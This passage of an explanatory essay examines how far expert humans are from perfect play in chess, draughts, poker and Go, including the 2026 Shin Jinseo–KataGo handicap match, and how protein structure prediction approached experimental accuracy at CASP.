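A simple formula roughly fits the players' actual error rates. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. If β is the blunder potential, then

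error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the online amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. Putting those values into the formula gives:

| Blunder potential | Random player | Online amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 38% | 8% |

The very best players therefore still had measurable room to improve, even with six pieces or fewer on the board. Some of the difference between the two groups is probably due to time limits, since the amateur analysis concentrates on games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves, while international tournaments usually allow far more.

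Within each group, the error rate fell smoothly as ratings rose and levelled off near the top. Difficulty affected the error rate more than rating did. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, even the weakest made fewer errors at a given blunder potential than the strongest made when it was 0.2 higher. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, made errors more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

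Anderson and colleagues then tested how well each factor could predict errors. They built a set of amateur decisions in which half were blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Using the players' ratings raised accuracy to only 55%, and using the time left on the clock raised it to 53%. Using features of the position raised it to 75%, and adding ratings and time brought no improvement. When they compared decisions in exactly the same position, ratings predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

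Skill still matters, because small differences in error rates accumulate. Over 20 decisions in a row with a blunder potential of 0.5, the rates in the table imply that a typical tournament player has about an 18% chance of at least one blunder, and a typical online amateur about 73%, if errors are independent.

The amateurs' error rate rose sharply when they had only a few seconds left, but was nearly flat once they had more than about ten. Players who spent longer on a move were more likely to blunder, even in the same position, probably because they stopped to think when they did not know what to do.

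In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. In each example, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so the stronger players were not taking a calculated risk. Anderson and colleagues did not explain the pattern, but it shows that higher-rated players are not necessarily closer to perfect play in every kind of position.

An online quiz promoted on two chess forums also tested whether people can tell where others go wrong. Its 720 participants looked at pairs of positions from real games and guessed in which one White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the statistical model. The comparison favours the model because its measure of difficulty came from a table of perfect play.

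### Draughts, where the experts were nearly right

Capablanca feared that chess would come to resemble draughts, known in North America as checkers. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced a proof that perfect play by both sides in draughts leads to a draw, as grandmasters had conjectured for decades.

The proof combined two searches. One worked backwards to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. The other worked forwards from the start of the game until every line needed for the proof had reached one of those positions. The project ran on dozens of computers from 1989 to 2007, with one long break. It produced a strategy that never loses from the normal starting position, which is called a *weak* solution. A *strong* solution would give the result of all 500 billion billion positions, as the chess tables do for positions with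 few pieces.

Schaeffer and colleagues initially used a line of play from the draughts literature to guide their search. When they later compared the main lines of their proof with published human analysis, they found only unimportant mistakes in the analysis. People had studied these lines the most, so the comparison provides little evidence about how accurate human analysis is in rarer positions.

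Tournament practice also suggests that the leading players had little left to discover in the ordinary game. They considered the standard starting position boring, and organisers chose the first three moves at random, from roughly 300 possible sequences, to take players into less familiar openings. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest draughts player ever, still lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

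The program Chinook was a harder test for Tinsley than his human opponents. Tinsley beat it in London in 1992 and had to withdraw from a rematch in 1994 (IEEE Spectrum, *Checkers Solved*, 2007). He won the 1992 match by four games to two, with 33 draws. People had beaten him three times in four decades and Chinook beat him twice in 39 games, so his human opponents had evidently failed to exploit some of his mistakes. Even so, he avoided defeat in about 95% of the games against a program that was already close to his own strength. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player.

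The top players did have blind spots. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a position that masters regarded as a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook disproved this in less than a second. Another position, from the backward search, takes 279 single moves to force a win, and no player could be expected to find them all at the board. Experts were close to the ceiling in the positions that arose in their own games, but could be far from it in others.

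Draws also compress the Elo scale in draughts. In 2004 the draughts programs Cake++ and KingsRow played 624 games against each other, and 620 were draws. Cake++ won three games and KingsRow won one, which corresponds to a gap of about one Elo point.

### Measuring distance in poker

Chance and hidden cards make errors harder to define in poker, because a player can make the best possible bet and still lose. Researchers therefore measure a whole strategy by its *exploitability*, the average amount per game that an opponent could win by knowing the strategy exactly and always making the best reply, with the two players taking turns as dealer. A perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero.

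In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a player chooses rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and the loser of each game pays the winner one coin. An opponent who always chooses paper will win half of the games, tie a quarter and lose a quarter. The opponent's average gain, ½ − ¼ = ¼ of a coin per game, is the player's exploitability. An opponent who chose all three equally often would be playing perfectly, in the sense of being unbeatable, but would gain nothing on average. Exploitability therefore measures how much a player could lose to an opponent who had found every weakness, which may be far more than the player loses in practice.

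Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that the game was "essentially weakly solved". It has about 14 trillion distinct decision points, counting situations that look the same to the player to act as one. Their program improved its strategy by playing against itself repeatedly, each time reducing its *regret*, which is how much better it could have done with other choices.

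The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per game, so the best possible opponent would gain about one big blind every thousand games. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 big blinds over the same number of games, because players must bet half a big blind when they are the dealer and a whole one when they are not.

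An earlier program, Polaris, beat a group of professionals at this game in 2008. The professionals did not find its weaknesses in the time they had, but researchers later calculated that an ideal opponent could have won roughly a quarter of a bet per game from it, hundreds of times more than from the 2015 strategy. So a program could beat leading professionals and still be far from the ceiling on this measure.

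Nobody can calculate the same figure for a professional, since that would require knowing how the person would act at every decision point. The solution therefore gives an exact distance from perfect play only for programs. It also proved that the dealer has a significant advantage, as experts had believed.

### Solved games and open-ended work

The games that computers have solved are not a random sample. Schaeffer and colleagues note that every game solved before draughts had relatively few positions, made good moves relatively easy to choose, or both. In draughts, players must capture when they can, which clears the board quickly and made the proof much shorter. People might do unusually well at games simple enough for a computer to solve.

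The size of a game, however, is a poor guide to how close experts come to perfect play. The ending of queen against rook has 1.9 million positions, and Browne, Karpov and Kasparov all failed at it on their first attempts. Draughts has more than 100 trillion times as many positions, yet Tinsley hardly ever lost. A likely reason is the quality of the opposition. Draughts masters had tested the same openings against one another for generations, while almost nobody had faced a perfect defence with the rook before Thompson's program. Two cases cannot establish this, but they are a reason to ask what opposition or feedback experts have had before relying on their view of the ceiling.

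Most skilled work also lacks the features that made these measurements possible. A scientist choosing what to study has no complete list of options and no set of finished positions to work backwards from. Anderson and colleagues propose asking whether a doctor's experience or the difficulty of the case better predicts a wrong diagnosis. Later tests could often show which diagnoses were wrong, but researchers would also need to estimate the irreducible error to judge how many of those mistakes were avoidable.

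## Chess and Go after programs overtook the best players

Nobody has solved chess or full-sized Go, so nobody knows exactly how far any player is from perfect play. But programs now beat the best people at both games, and perfect play must be at least as strong as the strongest program. The best humans are therefore at least as far from perfect play as they are from the strongest program.

### The rating gap and draws in chess

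IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a program running on a personal computer. The gap has since grown. Stockfish is rated about 3650 on computer rating lists, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. With a gap of about 770 points, the Elo formula predicts that Carlsen at his best would score about one point in 100 games, for example with two draws and 98 losses. This estimate is rough because the computer ratings are based on games between programs, and grandmasters no longer play enough serious games against top programs to calibrate the two scales against each other.

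The best chess programs draw with one another so often from the usual position that organisers of computer tournaments make them start from openings that favour one side. Each pair of programs plays the same opening twice, with colours reversed. Top correspondence players, who can consult these programs, draw about 95% of their games with one another.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), DeepMind researchers and Kramnik used it to compare ordinary chess with nine variants, including one that banned castling and one that let pawns advance two squares at any stage of the game. Under the ordinary rules, AlphaZero drew about 88% of its games against itself with one second per move, and about 98% with one minute. Some variants produced more wins, but draws were still the most common result in all of them. The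 high draw rate therefore doesn't depend on any one of the rules the researchers changed.

### Why frequent draws suggest a nearby ceiling

If chess is a draw with best play, two nearly perfect players will draw almost all their games. DeepMind's study of AlphaZero playing itself fits this prediction. Raising the thinking time from one second to one minute for both sides gave neither an advantage, but far fewer games were decisive. AlphaZero had evidently lost many of the one-second games through mistakes that a longer search could find, and at one minute it made few mistakes that it could exploit as the opponent.

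The reverse does not follow for people or for programs, least of all when a program plays itself, because both sides then have exactly the same blind spots.

Games between programs built in different ways are better evidence. In a match of 1,000 games that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew 839 against a version of Stockfish that judged positions with rules written by programmers. Stockfish had weaknesses that years of games against similar programs had not removed. But AlphaZero's score of about 57% corresponds to a lead of only some 50 Elo points, and Stockfish avoided defeat in 84.5% of the games, so the new method had found some room for improvement, but not much as measured by results.

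These figures, combined with the University at Buffalo's argument that perfect play would be rated no higher than the 3800s, imply that the best human players are between 770 and 1,000 points below the ceiling. Most of that distance is between people and today's programs. The 1,000-point figure is only as reliable as the Buffalo argument, which depends on an unproven premise.

Capablanca correctly expected that sufficiently strong players would draw nearly all their games, but he overestimated how close human masters were to that strength. Today's programs, and people who can consult them, can draw almost at will. A grandmaster playing alone can often draw with another grandmaster but would nearly always lose to Stockfish.

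### AlphaGo's results and Ke Jie's reaction

In Go, programs were still much weaker than professionals when DeepMind began work on AlphaGo. They overtook the best people within about two years:

| Date | Program | Opponent | Program's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Leading professionals, in fast online games | 60–0 |
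| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | 3–0 |
| Published October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |

Lee had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He based this mainly on AlphaGo's games against Fan five months earlier, and he was estimating the program's strength, not the distance to perfect play. He lost the first three games and won only the fourth, a victory he called "priceless" (DW, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*, 2016).

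AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. DeepMind rated it at 5185, AlphaGo Master at 4858 and AlphaGo Lee at 3739. The gap of 1,446 points between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee implies that AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 4,000 against it. AlphaGo Lee was therefore far from perfect when it beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, although an observer at the time could have supposed it was close. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero 19 months later, and it won every game against AlphaGo Lee.

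Ke Jie judged human understanding of Go much more harshly than professionals traditionally had. After the online games, he wrote that computers had shown thousands of years of human tactics to be wrong, and that perhaps nobody had touched even the edge of the truth of Go. After his own match against AlphaGo, he compared it to a god.

### Who said that three stones would be enough

People disagree about who said the old line about playing God with three handicap stones. A contributor to hyperpape's thread thought that Otake Hideo, a leading Japanese professional from the 1970s onwards, "allegedly" did. In another forum discussion (xela, 2026, *Code Name*), one contributor credits Go Seigen with a more detailed version, in which the result would be uncertain with two stones, he would be fairly sure of winning with three, and he would stake his life on the game with four. Another contributor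 remembers only that some professionals claimed they would always win with three stones, or perhaps four.

None of these contributors gives a date or a published text, so it seems safe to say only that the saying is older than AlphaGo. The versions also imply different distances between professionals and perfect play. A professional who is fairly sure of winning with three stones must need fewer for an even game, perhaps two. One who needs three just to make the game even is about a stone further from perfect play. The four-stone version includes a safety margin because the player's life depends on the result, so it does not necessarily imply a greater distance.

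Fujisawa Hideyuki, another of Japan's leading players, was less confident. He reportedly said that if the god of Go knew 100, he himself knew five or six at most. Both remarks could be true, because a player may know a small fraction of what there is to know about Go and still lose by only a few dozen points if the moves they understand matter most.

### Handicap games before the 2026 match

After 2017 hardly anyone expected a professional to win an even game against a top program, so handicap games became the more informative test. FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave a two-stone handicap to any professional who challenged it online. In *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that FineArt usually won more than 90% of these games against average professionals and perhaps slightly less against the best. The games were casual, with one minute per move.

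Even after giving a two-stone handicap, FineArt was about 380 Elo points stronger than a typical professional at that speed, which is the lead that a 90% score corresponds to.

In January 2019 the South Korean program HanDol beat Shin Jinseo, then 18 and the country's top player. Aju News reported him as saying that there had been "a big difference in judgment" and that his generation would struggle to win even if they worked hard. That December, Lee Sedol played HanDol three times before retiring. He won the first game with a two-stone handicap, lost the second without a handicap, and lost the third with two stones again.

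An event in April 2026 varied the number of stones from game to game. The professionals had only five minutes each, plus three periods of 30 seconds. The results, as xela tallied them, were:

| Handicap stones | Games | Human wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

Professionals lost two out of three games with five stones, a larger handicap than any version of the saying allowed for. This suggests that the estimate depends heavily on thinking time, though seven very fast games cannot establish the right handicap.

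### The match between Shin Jinseo and KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, by then the world's top-ranked player, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, the open-source program that most Korean professionals use for training. He took a two-stone handicap in each game. 이 (2026), in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, reports that he said winning an even game against current programs was impossible, three stones would probably favour him, and two seemed worth trying. By the time he made this estimate, he had practised for years against programs stronger than himself, which Otake and Go Seigen never could.

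Shin Jinseo had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), had to stop calculating during its opponent's turns. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated news brief, lists the hardware as four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory in total, while some other accounts mention only three cards. Either setup would be a powerful home computer, but far less powerful than a data centre. The extra time and the two stones were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances, according to Efimenko's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

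The prize money made the match a more serious test than the games against FineArt. Shin Jinseo received 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win, and would also get a luxury car if he won at least twice.

Shin Jinseo lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). KataGo had played a very unusual third move. According to Morse's account of an interview Shin Jinseo gave afterwards, he took the move as a sign that the program was trying to exploit him and played too defensively. He then became too aggressive trying to make up for it, and started a fight in the centre that he lost.

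For the second game, Shin Jinseo used a plan he had prepared for more than a month, according to 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]*. He steered the opening into the "flying knife", an exceptionally long and complicated joseki (a standard sequence of moves in one corner). The sequence fills a large part of the board, leaving the stronger player fewer chances to win back the handicap. Shin had memorised the correct replies from KataGo's own analysis, a possibility that KataGo could not take into account.

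The middle of the game was much harder for him, and at one point he thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. The game lasted 290 moves according to 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, but 299 according to 羊城晚报. He won the third game on 21 July by 11.5 points in 221 moves (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

His own forecast of a fair handicap was therefore good, as far as three games can show. Before the match he had hoped to win all three, but after losing the first he thought even one win would be difficult. That loss changed his view of his chances much more than it should have.

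### What two stones are worth

Black moves first in Go, and on an empty board this is worth about seven points. White normally receives compensation, called komi, of around that amount. If having the first move is worth seven points to a player and letting the opponent have it costs seven, one whole extra turn is worth about 14. A player with two stones has the usual advantage of moving first plus one extra turn, so the simple estimate is

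7 + 14 = 21 points.

The actual value is slightly lower because the second stone adds a little less than the first and White received half a point of komi in this match. 羊城晚报 put the advantage at about 17 points, Morse put it at 18 to 18.5, and a student on Efimenko's course reported a program's estimate of 19. Eighteen points is about 5% of the board's 361 intersections.

Shin Jinseo gave up around 13 or 14 points of his initial lead in the second game and about seven in the third. He made roughly 110 moves in the third game, for a net loss of about 0.06 of a point per move. Morse noted that the result, taken literally, would mean that Shin Jinseo could have played a close game with the ordinary first move and no komi, but did not believe it. The score is an unreliable measure of how well either side played, because a player who is ahead will often give up points to keep the position simple,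 and the program may take risks to catch up that make its final margin worse.

Elo is harder to work out, because a weaker player's chance in an even game is too small to measure directly. Different assumptions give very different answers:

| Basis | Elo value of two stones | Stronger player's expected score without a handicap |
|---|---|---|
| hyperpape's figure of over 400 points for three stones | at least 270 | at least 83% |
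| AlphaGo Master's 63 straight wins | at least 525 | at least 95% |
| DeepMind's comparison of two AlphaGo versions | about 750 | about 99% |

The figure of 525 points comes from AlphaGo Master's 63 consecutive wins. A program with less than about a 0.95 probability of winning each game would have less than a 5% chance of winning 63 in a row. A win probability of about 0.95 corresponds to a gap of about 525 points. If KataGo leads Shin Jinseo by at least as much as AlphaGo Master led its opponents, and two stones cancel that lead, then two stones are worth at least 525 points. Shin Jinseo may well be stronger than those opponents were, but KataGo has also had years of further training.

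The last row uses DeepMind's 2017 statement that AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee a three-stone handicap. Their ratings differed by 1,119 points, or about 373 per stone. DeepMind's researchers warned that the handicap applied to games between these programs and might not carry over to games against people.

A value of 500 points or more seems most plausible, given how rarely professionals have beaten top programs in even games. The match adds very little to this estimate, because a player whose real chance of winning each game was anywhere from about 9% to 99% could plausibly win two out of three.

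### How well KataGo plays with a handicap

Some commentators on the match argued that KataGo is poor at exploiting weaker opponents because it learned mainly from games against players of its own strength. A player who has given two stones starts well behind and can win only if the opponent makes mistakes. The best strategy is to set difficult problems, even by playing moves that a perfect opponent could refute. A program that chooses its moves on the assumption of perfect replies will avoid such moves and may lose by a few points.

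The argument is only partly right, because KataGo does have a handicap mode. Morse explained to Lantz that its developers trained it by having one copy of KataGo play against another that could examine fewer possible continuations, for example 800 against 50. The copy that could examine more learned to make aggressive moves that its opponent could not work out in time. When a user selects a handicap game, KataGo estimates how large an advantage in calculation would balance the handicap and plays as if it had that advantage.

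This is still training against a weaker copy of KataGo, which probably makes different mistakes from a professional because it calculates less. Someone who had memorised the flying knife could play it easily, even though it was difficult to calculate.

Morse thought the strange third move in the first game was a sign that the handicap mode was on, but believed the organisers had turned down some of its features. Next year's match may keep the two stones but use the full handicap mode and let KataGo calculate during its opponent's turns. If Shin Jinseo lost heavily, it would suggest that the 2026 settings had made the distance look smaller than it was.

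In chess, training an engine for handicap games has had a large effect. Grandmasters used to expect to win comfortably against ordinary engines that started without a knight. Programmers then trained a version of the engine Leela specifically to play without one, and it has beaten many grandmasters in fast games. The grandmasters had not become weaker, but the new version was better at leading people into mistakes. In Go, a perfect player who also understood human weaknesses could probably give Shin Jinseo a larger handicap than KataGo can.

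### Whether professionals misjudged the distance

Judged by win rate, the professionals who thought they were close to perfect play were badly wrong. A player rated 500 points higher than an opponent wins about 95 games in 100, and AlphaGo Master lost none of its 63 games against leading players. Anyone who took "three stones from God" to mean that a champion would still win an occasional even game would have been far too optimistic.

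The gap between the best Go players and the programs was much smaller in handicap stones than in game results. The best player in the world needed only two stones to compete with one of the strongest programs ever built. Professionals had given their estimate in stones, so stones are the fairest unit for judging it. Because Go has hardly any draws, a player who is only slightly weaker in stones can still lose almost every game.

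But the saying was about professionals of an earlier generation, and Shin Jinseo is unusual even today. Morse considers him more dominant in Go than Carlsen is in chess, and Shin has studied with programs for years. Typical professionals still trailed FineArt by about 380 Elo points after receiving two stones. If a stone is worth 260 to 375 points, as the two higher estimates imply, they would have needed another 1 to 1.5 stones to make the games even, for a total of 3 to 3.5 stones against an imperfect program.

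Three stones was therefore probably too low for a champion before 2016. Go Seigen's supposed estimate, that the result would be uncertain at two stones, looks clearly too confident. Even so, an error of a stone or two is impressive given that nobody had ever played an opponent that strong. The estimate is also much more accurate than Ke Jie's remark suggests, if he meant that human strategy was worthless. A player who did not understand Go at all would lose to the best program by more than 5% of the board.

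Professionals may have had a reasonable basis for their estimate. They could review a game and add up the points lost through each mistake they found, which would have captured the large errors but not the many small ones. They could not tell directly from this total how often a stronger player would win.

### Why the strongest program is only a lower bound

KataGo has passed many earlier programs without anyone knowing how much further it could improve. In 2019 its developer reported in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* that KataGo had matched Facebook's ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on up to 28 graphics processors. Facebook had used thousands of processors and about fifty times as much computation. A contributor to the forum thread *Anyone else looking forward to this?* claims that today's programs are at least two stones stronger than AlphaGo, even on home computers.

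The gap between two programs, measured in handicap stones, can't simply be added to the gap between a program and a person. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee three stones, and programs have improved since. Adding these gaps would put today's programs more than three stones above Lee Sedol, and Shin Jinseo would have to be over a stone better than Lee to compete with them at a two-stone handicap. Part of that difference may be real human improvement, but some of it probably comes from programs being unusually good at exploiting their predecessors' weaknesses.

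Chess programs draw more often as they approach the ceiling, so their draw rate gives some evidence of how close they are. In Go, two equally strong programs each win about half their games whether they are almost perfect or far from it, so their results against each other don't show whether they are near the ceiling.

KataGo also has weaknesses unrelated to deep strategy. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it without a handicap, as Choi reports in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. Pelrine had learned his tactics from a program written by the company FAR AI, which played more than a million games to find KataGo's weaknesses. He slowly surrounded one of KataGo's groups while making distracting moves elsewhere, and KataGo did not respond to the danger in time. Pelrine said an amateur of intermediate strength could learn the method, and FAR AI's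 chief executive said finding the weakness was "surprisingly easy", according to Choi.

A perfect player would have won all 15 games. Elo ratings cannot sensibly describe Pelrine's result against KataGo, because they would rank him above Shin Jinseo, who would beat him easily. The poker program Polaris had likewise beaten professionals despite large weaknesses. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Pelrine's wins. 천 claims only that Shin was the first professional to defeat it in an official game.

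KataGo makes mistakes in ordinary positions too. KataGo Books, a project that uses long searches to build tables of best moves for small boards, found several errors in the program's normal judgement on the 7 × 7 board, which has only 49 intersections. Morse says that on the full board KataGo sometimes misreads very complicated fights over whether a group of stones will survive. Enthusiasts collect such positions so that KataGo's developers can train it on them.

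None of this reduces the gap between professionals and perfect play. If KataGo is two stones stronger than Shin Jinseo and still makes mistakes, a perfect player must be more than two stones stronger than him, though nobody knows how much more.

### What professionals learned from the programs

Shin, Kim and colleagues found that professional Go players' moves improved markedly in the few years after AlphaGo. Human memory and reasoning could not have changed biologically in that time, so the preceding 66-year plateau must have come mostly from the methods and information available to players, not from a limit of the human brain.

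KataGo made learning easier because it estimates the score as well as the chance of winning. Earlier programs gave only the chance of winning, while Go players naturally think in points. A professional could now see that a familiar move lost, say, a point and a half, a loss too small for other professionals to notice or agree on.

Morse says many players expected to copy new patterns from the programs but learned the more general lesson that they could break off almost any standard sequence and play elsewhere if the rest of the board made that worthwhile. Shin Jinseo combined this kind of understanding with memorisation when he prepared the flying knife.

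The improvement was measured with KataGo, so a player who imitates KataGo will score better even where its moves are mistakes. The handicap match is a partial check, since Shin Jinseo had to win actual games. But no champion from before 2016 played KataGo with two stones, so the match can't show how much of Shin's strength came from studying with programs.

Some of the remaining gap may come from human limits. Morse thought that Shin Jinseo calculated sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo during the match. Shin had difficulty when he had worked out two very different continuations that left him ahead by perhaps seven or eight points and had to decide which was better. Morse thinks no human can judge all the details correctly in such cases. Shin had described the same difference in judgement after losing to HanDol seven years earlier.

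## Protein structure prediction and its experimental standard

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, quickly and cheaply, but finding its shape takes much more work. Researchers scatter X-rays off a crystal of the protein, image frozen copies with an electron microscope (cryo-EM), or measure how its atoms behave in a strong magnetic field (nuclear magnetic resonance, or NMR). For half a century, other researchers tried to calculate the shape from the sequence.

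Researchers predicting protein structures had something close to an answer key, because experimenters could determine the structures independently. Go players before 2016 lacked such a standard because they had no perfect opponent to measure themselves against. The researchers also used programs, which many groups guided by hand, and for much of the field's history the guided programs did better than fully automatic ones.

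### A blind contest and its score

The main test is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers look for proteins whose structures experimenters are about to solve, or have solved but not made public. Participants receive the sequences and typically have three weeks to return their models, while automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures without knowing who submitted each model, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The targets are harder on average than a randomly chosen new structure, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out.

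The usual score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Software lays the model over the experimental structure and measures how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its proper place. Distances are in ångströms (Å), and one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. If P1 is the percentage of these atoms within 1 Å of the right position, P2 the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then

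GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4.

In a made-up chain of ten amino acids, the atoms are off by 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7, 2.5, 3.6, 6 and 11 Å. Four are within 1 Å, six within 2 Å, eight within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å. The score is the average of these percentages, (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 67.5.

The atom that is 11 Å off would lower the score by the same amount if it were 50 Å off, so one badly placed loop cannot ruin a good model's score. A model with every atom 0.9 Å out of place would score a perfect 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes a stricter version of the score, which uses cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å and would give the ten-atom model 47.5.

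A random model typically scores between 20 and 30. A model that scores above about 50 usually has the right overall fold, and one above about 75 also has many atomic details right.

### Why 90 counted as experimental accuracy

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, treated models scoring above 90 as competitive with experiment. A score of 90 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 Å. They reasoned that experimental errors make a score of 100 very unlikely. They expected a limit of roughly 90 because the best models of the easiest proteins had scored about that in earlier rounds.

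That second argument bases the ceiling on the performance of earlier programs. In 2020 the best models of the easiest proteins averaged about 95, and many scored higher. The old figure of 90 therefore partly reflected the limits of those earlier programs, at least for proteins with good experimental data. Even with an external standard, experts had underestimated the ceiling by several points because they inferred it from scores that had levelled off.

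### The scores from 1994 to 2020

Overall scores improved rapidly from a very low level in the first few rounds, then rose very little until 2018. Predictors did well when they could find and adapt a *template*, a related protein whose structure was already known. Their models were less accurate when the target was less similar to any known structure, and accuracy dropped sharply on the hardest targets.

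In 2018 the trend stayed above 60 even for the hardest targets. The first version of AlphaFold, a program by DeepMind, produced the most accurate models overall, but several other groups had also improved substantially. Kryshtafovych and colleagues checked whether the 2018 targets were easier than those of 2016 and found the difficulty almost unchanged.

With AlphaFold2's models included, the 2020 trend ran from about 95 on the easiest targets to about 85 on the hardest. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives AlphaFold2's average over 96 targets as 88. About two-thirds of the targets had a model above 90. Among targets with no detectable relative of known structure, about 30% had a model above 90, and 75% had one scoring at least 80. Another group beat AlphaFold2 on only four targets. The rest of the field had also improved, since automatic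 servers in 2020, which did not include AlphaFold2, roughly matched the best results of 2018.

### What experts believed before 2018

Presenting AlphaFold as a case in which experts thought prediction had reached its limit, as people sometimes do, conflates three claims: that methods had stalled, that a solution was decades away, and that no method could do much better.

The contest's own papers support the claim of a stall. In their 2019 overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues described "very limited overall improvement" in most recent rounds before 2018, though they added that more detailed analysis had shown progress in specific areas. Kinch, Li and colleagues, who assessed the hard targets in 2014, singled out several outstanding predictions, including one by David Baker's group for a protein 256 amino acids long.

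There is less evidence that experts thought a solution was decades away. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were members of the 2020 assessment team, called the result "an astonishing breakthrough". They had evidently not expected it that year, but an expert could have been astonished whether they had expected a solution in 2025 or in 2060. Only forecasts from before 2018 could show which expectation was more common.

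There is little evidence that experts thought prediction had reached its limit. The scores clearly showed that models of hard proteins were far less accurate than experimental structures. Biologists also believed that a protein's sequence specifies its structure, so they had reason to think that a better method could predict it.

Some experts did believe in a narrower limit, one that applied to methods that learn from data. In 2008 the organisers added a category for refining rough models. Kryshtafovych and colleagues recall in their 2021 overview that the organisers considered methods that learn from data "ultimately limited in accuracy" and expected that atomic accuracy would require simulating the forces between atoms. They concluded that this had probably been wrong, because no refined model in 2020 approached the accuracy that AlphaFold2 had reached directly.

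### How related sequences reveal contacts

Much of the information that ended the stall was in the sequences of related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, evolution tends to change them together, and a program can use this *co-evolution* to work out which parts of the chain are close to each other:

1. Collect versions of the same protein from many species and line them up, so that each column holds the same position in every version.
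2. Look for columns that vary together. Suppose that position 10 has a positive charge and touches position 80, which has a negative one. If a mutation makes position 10 negative, the two will repel each other, and the protein may work properly again only if position 80 becomes positive. Across species, the two columns will tend to hold opposite charges.
3. Remove indirect links. If position 80 also touches position 120, then positions 10 and 120 may vary together without touching. In a simple case where each touching pair has a correlation of 0.8, the chain of influence alone gives positions 10 and 120 a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
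4. Treat the remaining pairs as contacts, and search for a shape of the chain that brings all of them together.

Researchers had been trying to predict contacts from correlations between positions for a quarter of a century, but indirect correlations misled them. A protein of 200 amino acids has 19,900 pairs of positions, and judging each pair separately produces many false contacts, because two positions can be correlated merely through their links to a third. The breakthrough methods analyzed all pairs together to identify these indirect correlations.

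CASP measured progress on hard targets by taking each program's most confident contact predictions, one for every five amino acids in the chain, and counting how many were correct. It used only pairs at least 24 places apart, because neighbours in the chain are close together anyway. The figures below come from the 2019 overview and *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, and the last column applies them to a protein of 200 amino acids.

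| Round | Best share of correct contacts | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| For many years before 2014 | 20% or slightly more | about 8 |
| 2014 | 27% | 11 |
| 2016 | 47% | 19 |
| 2018 | 70–74% | 28–30 |
| 2020 | 75% | 30 |

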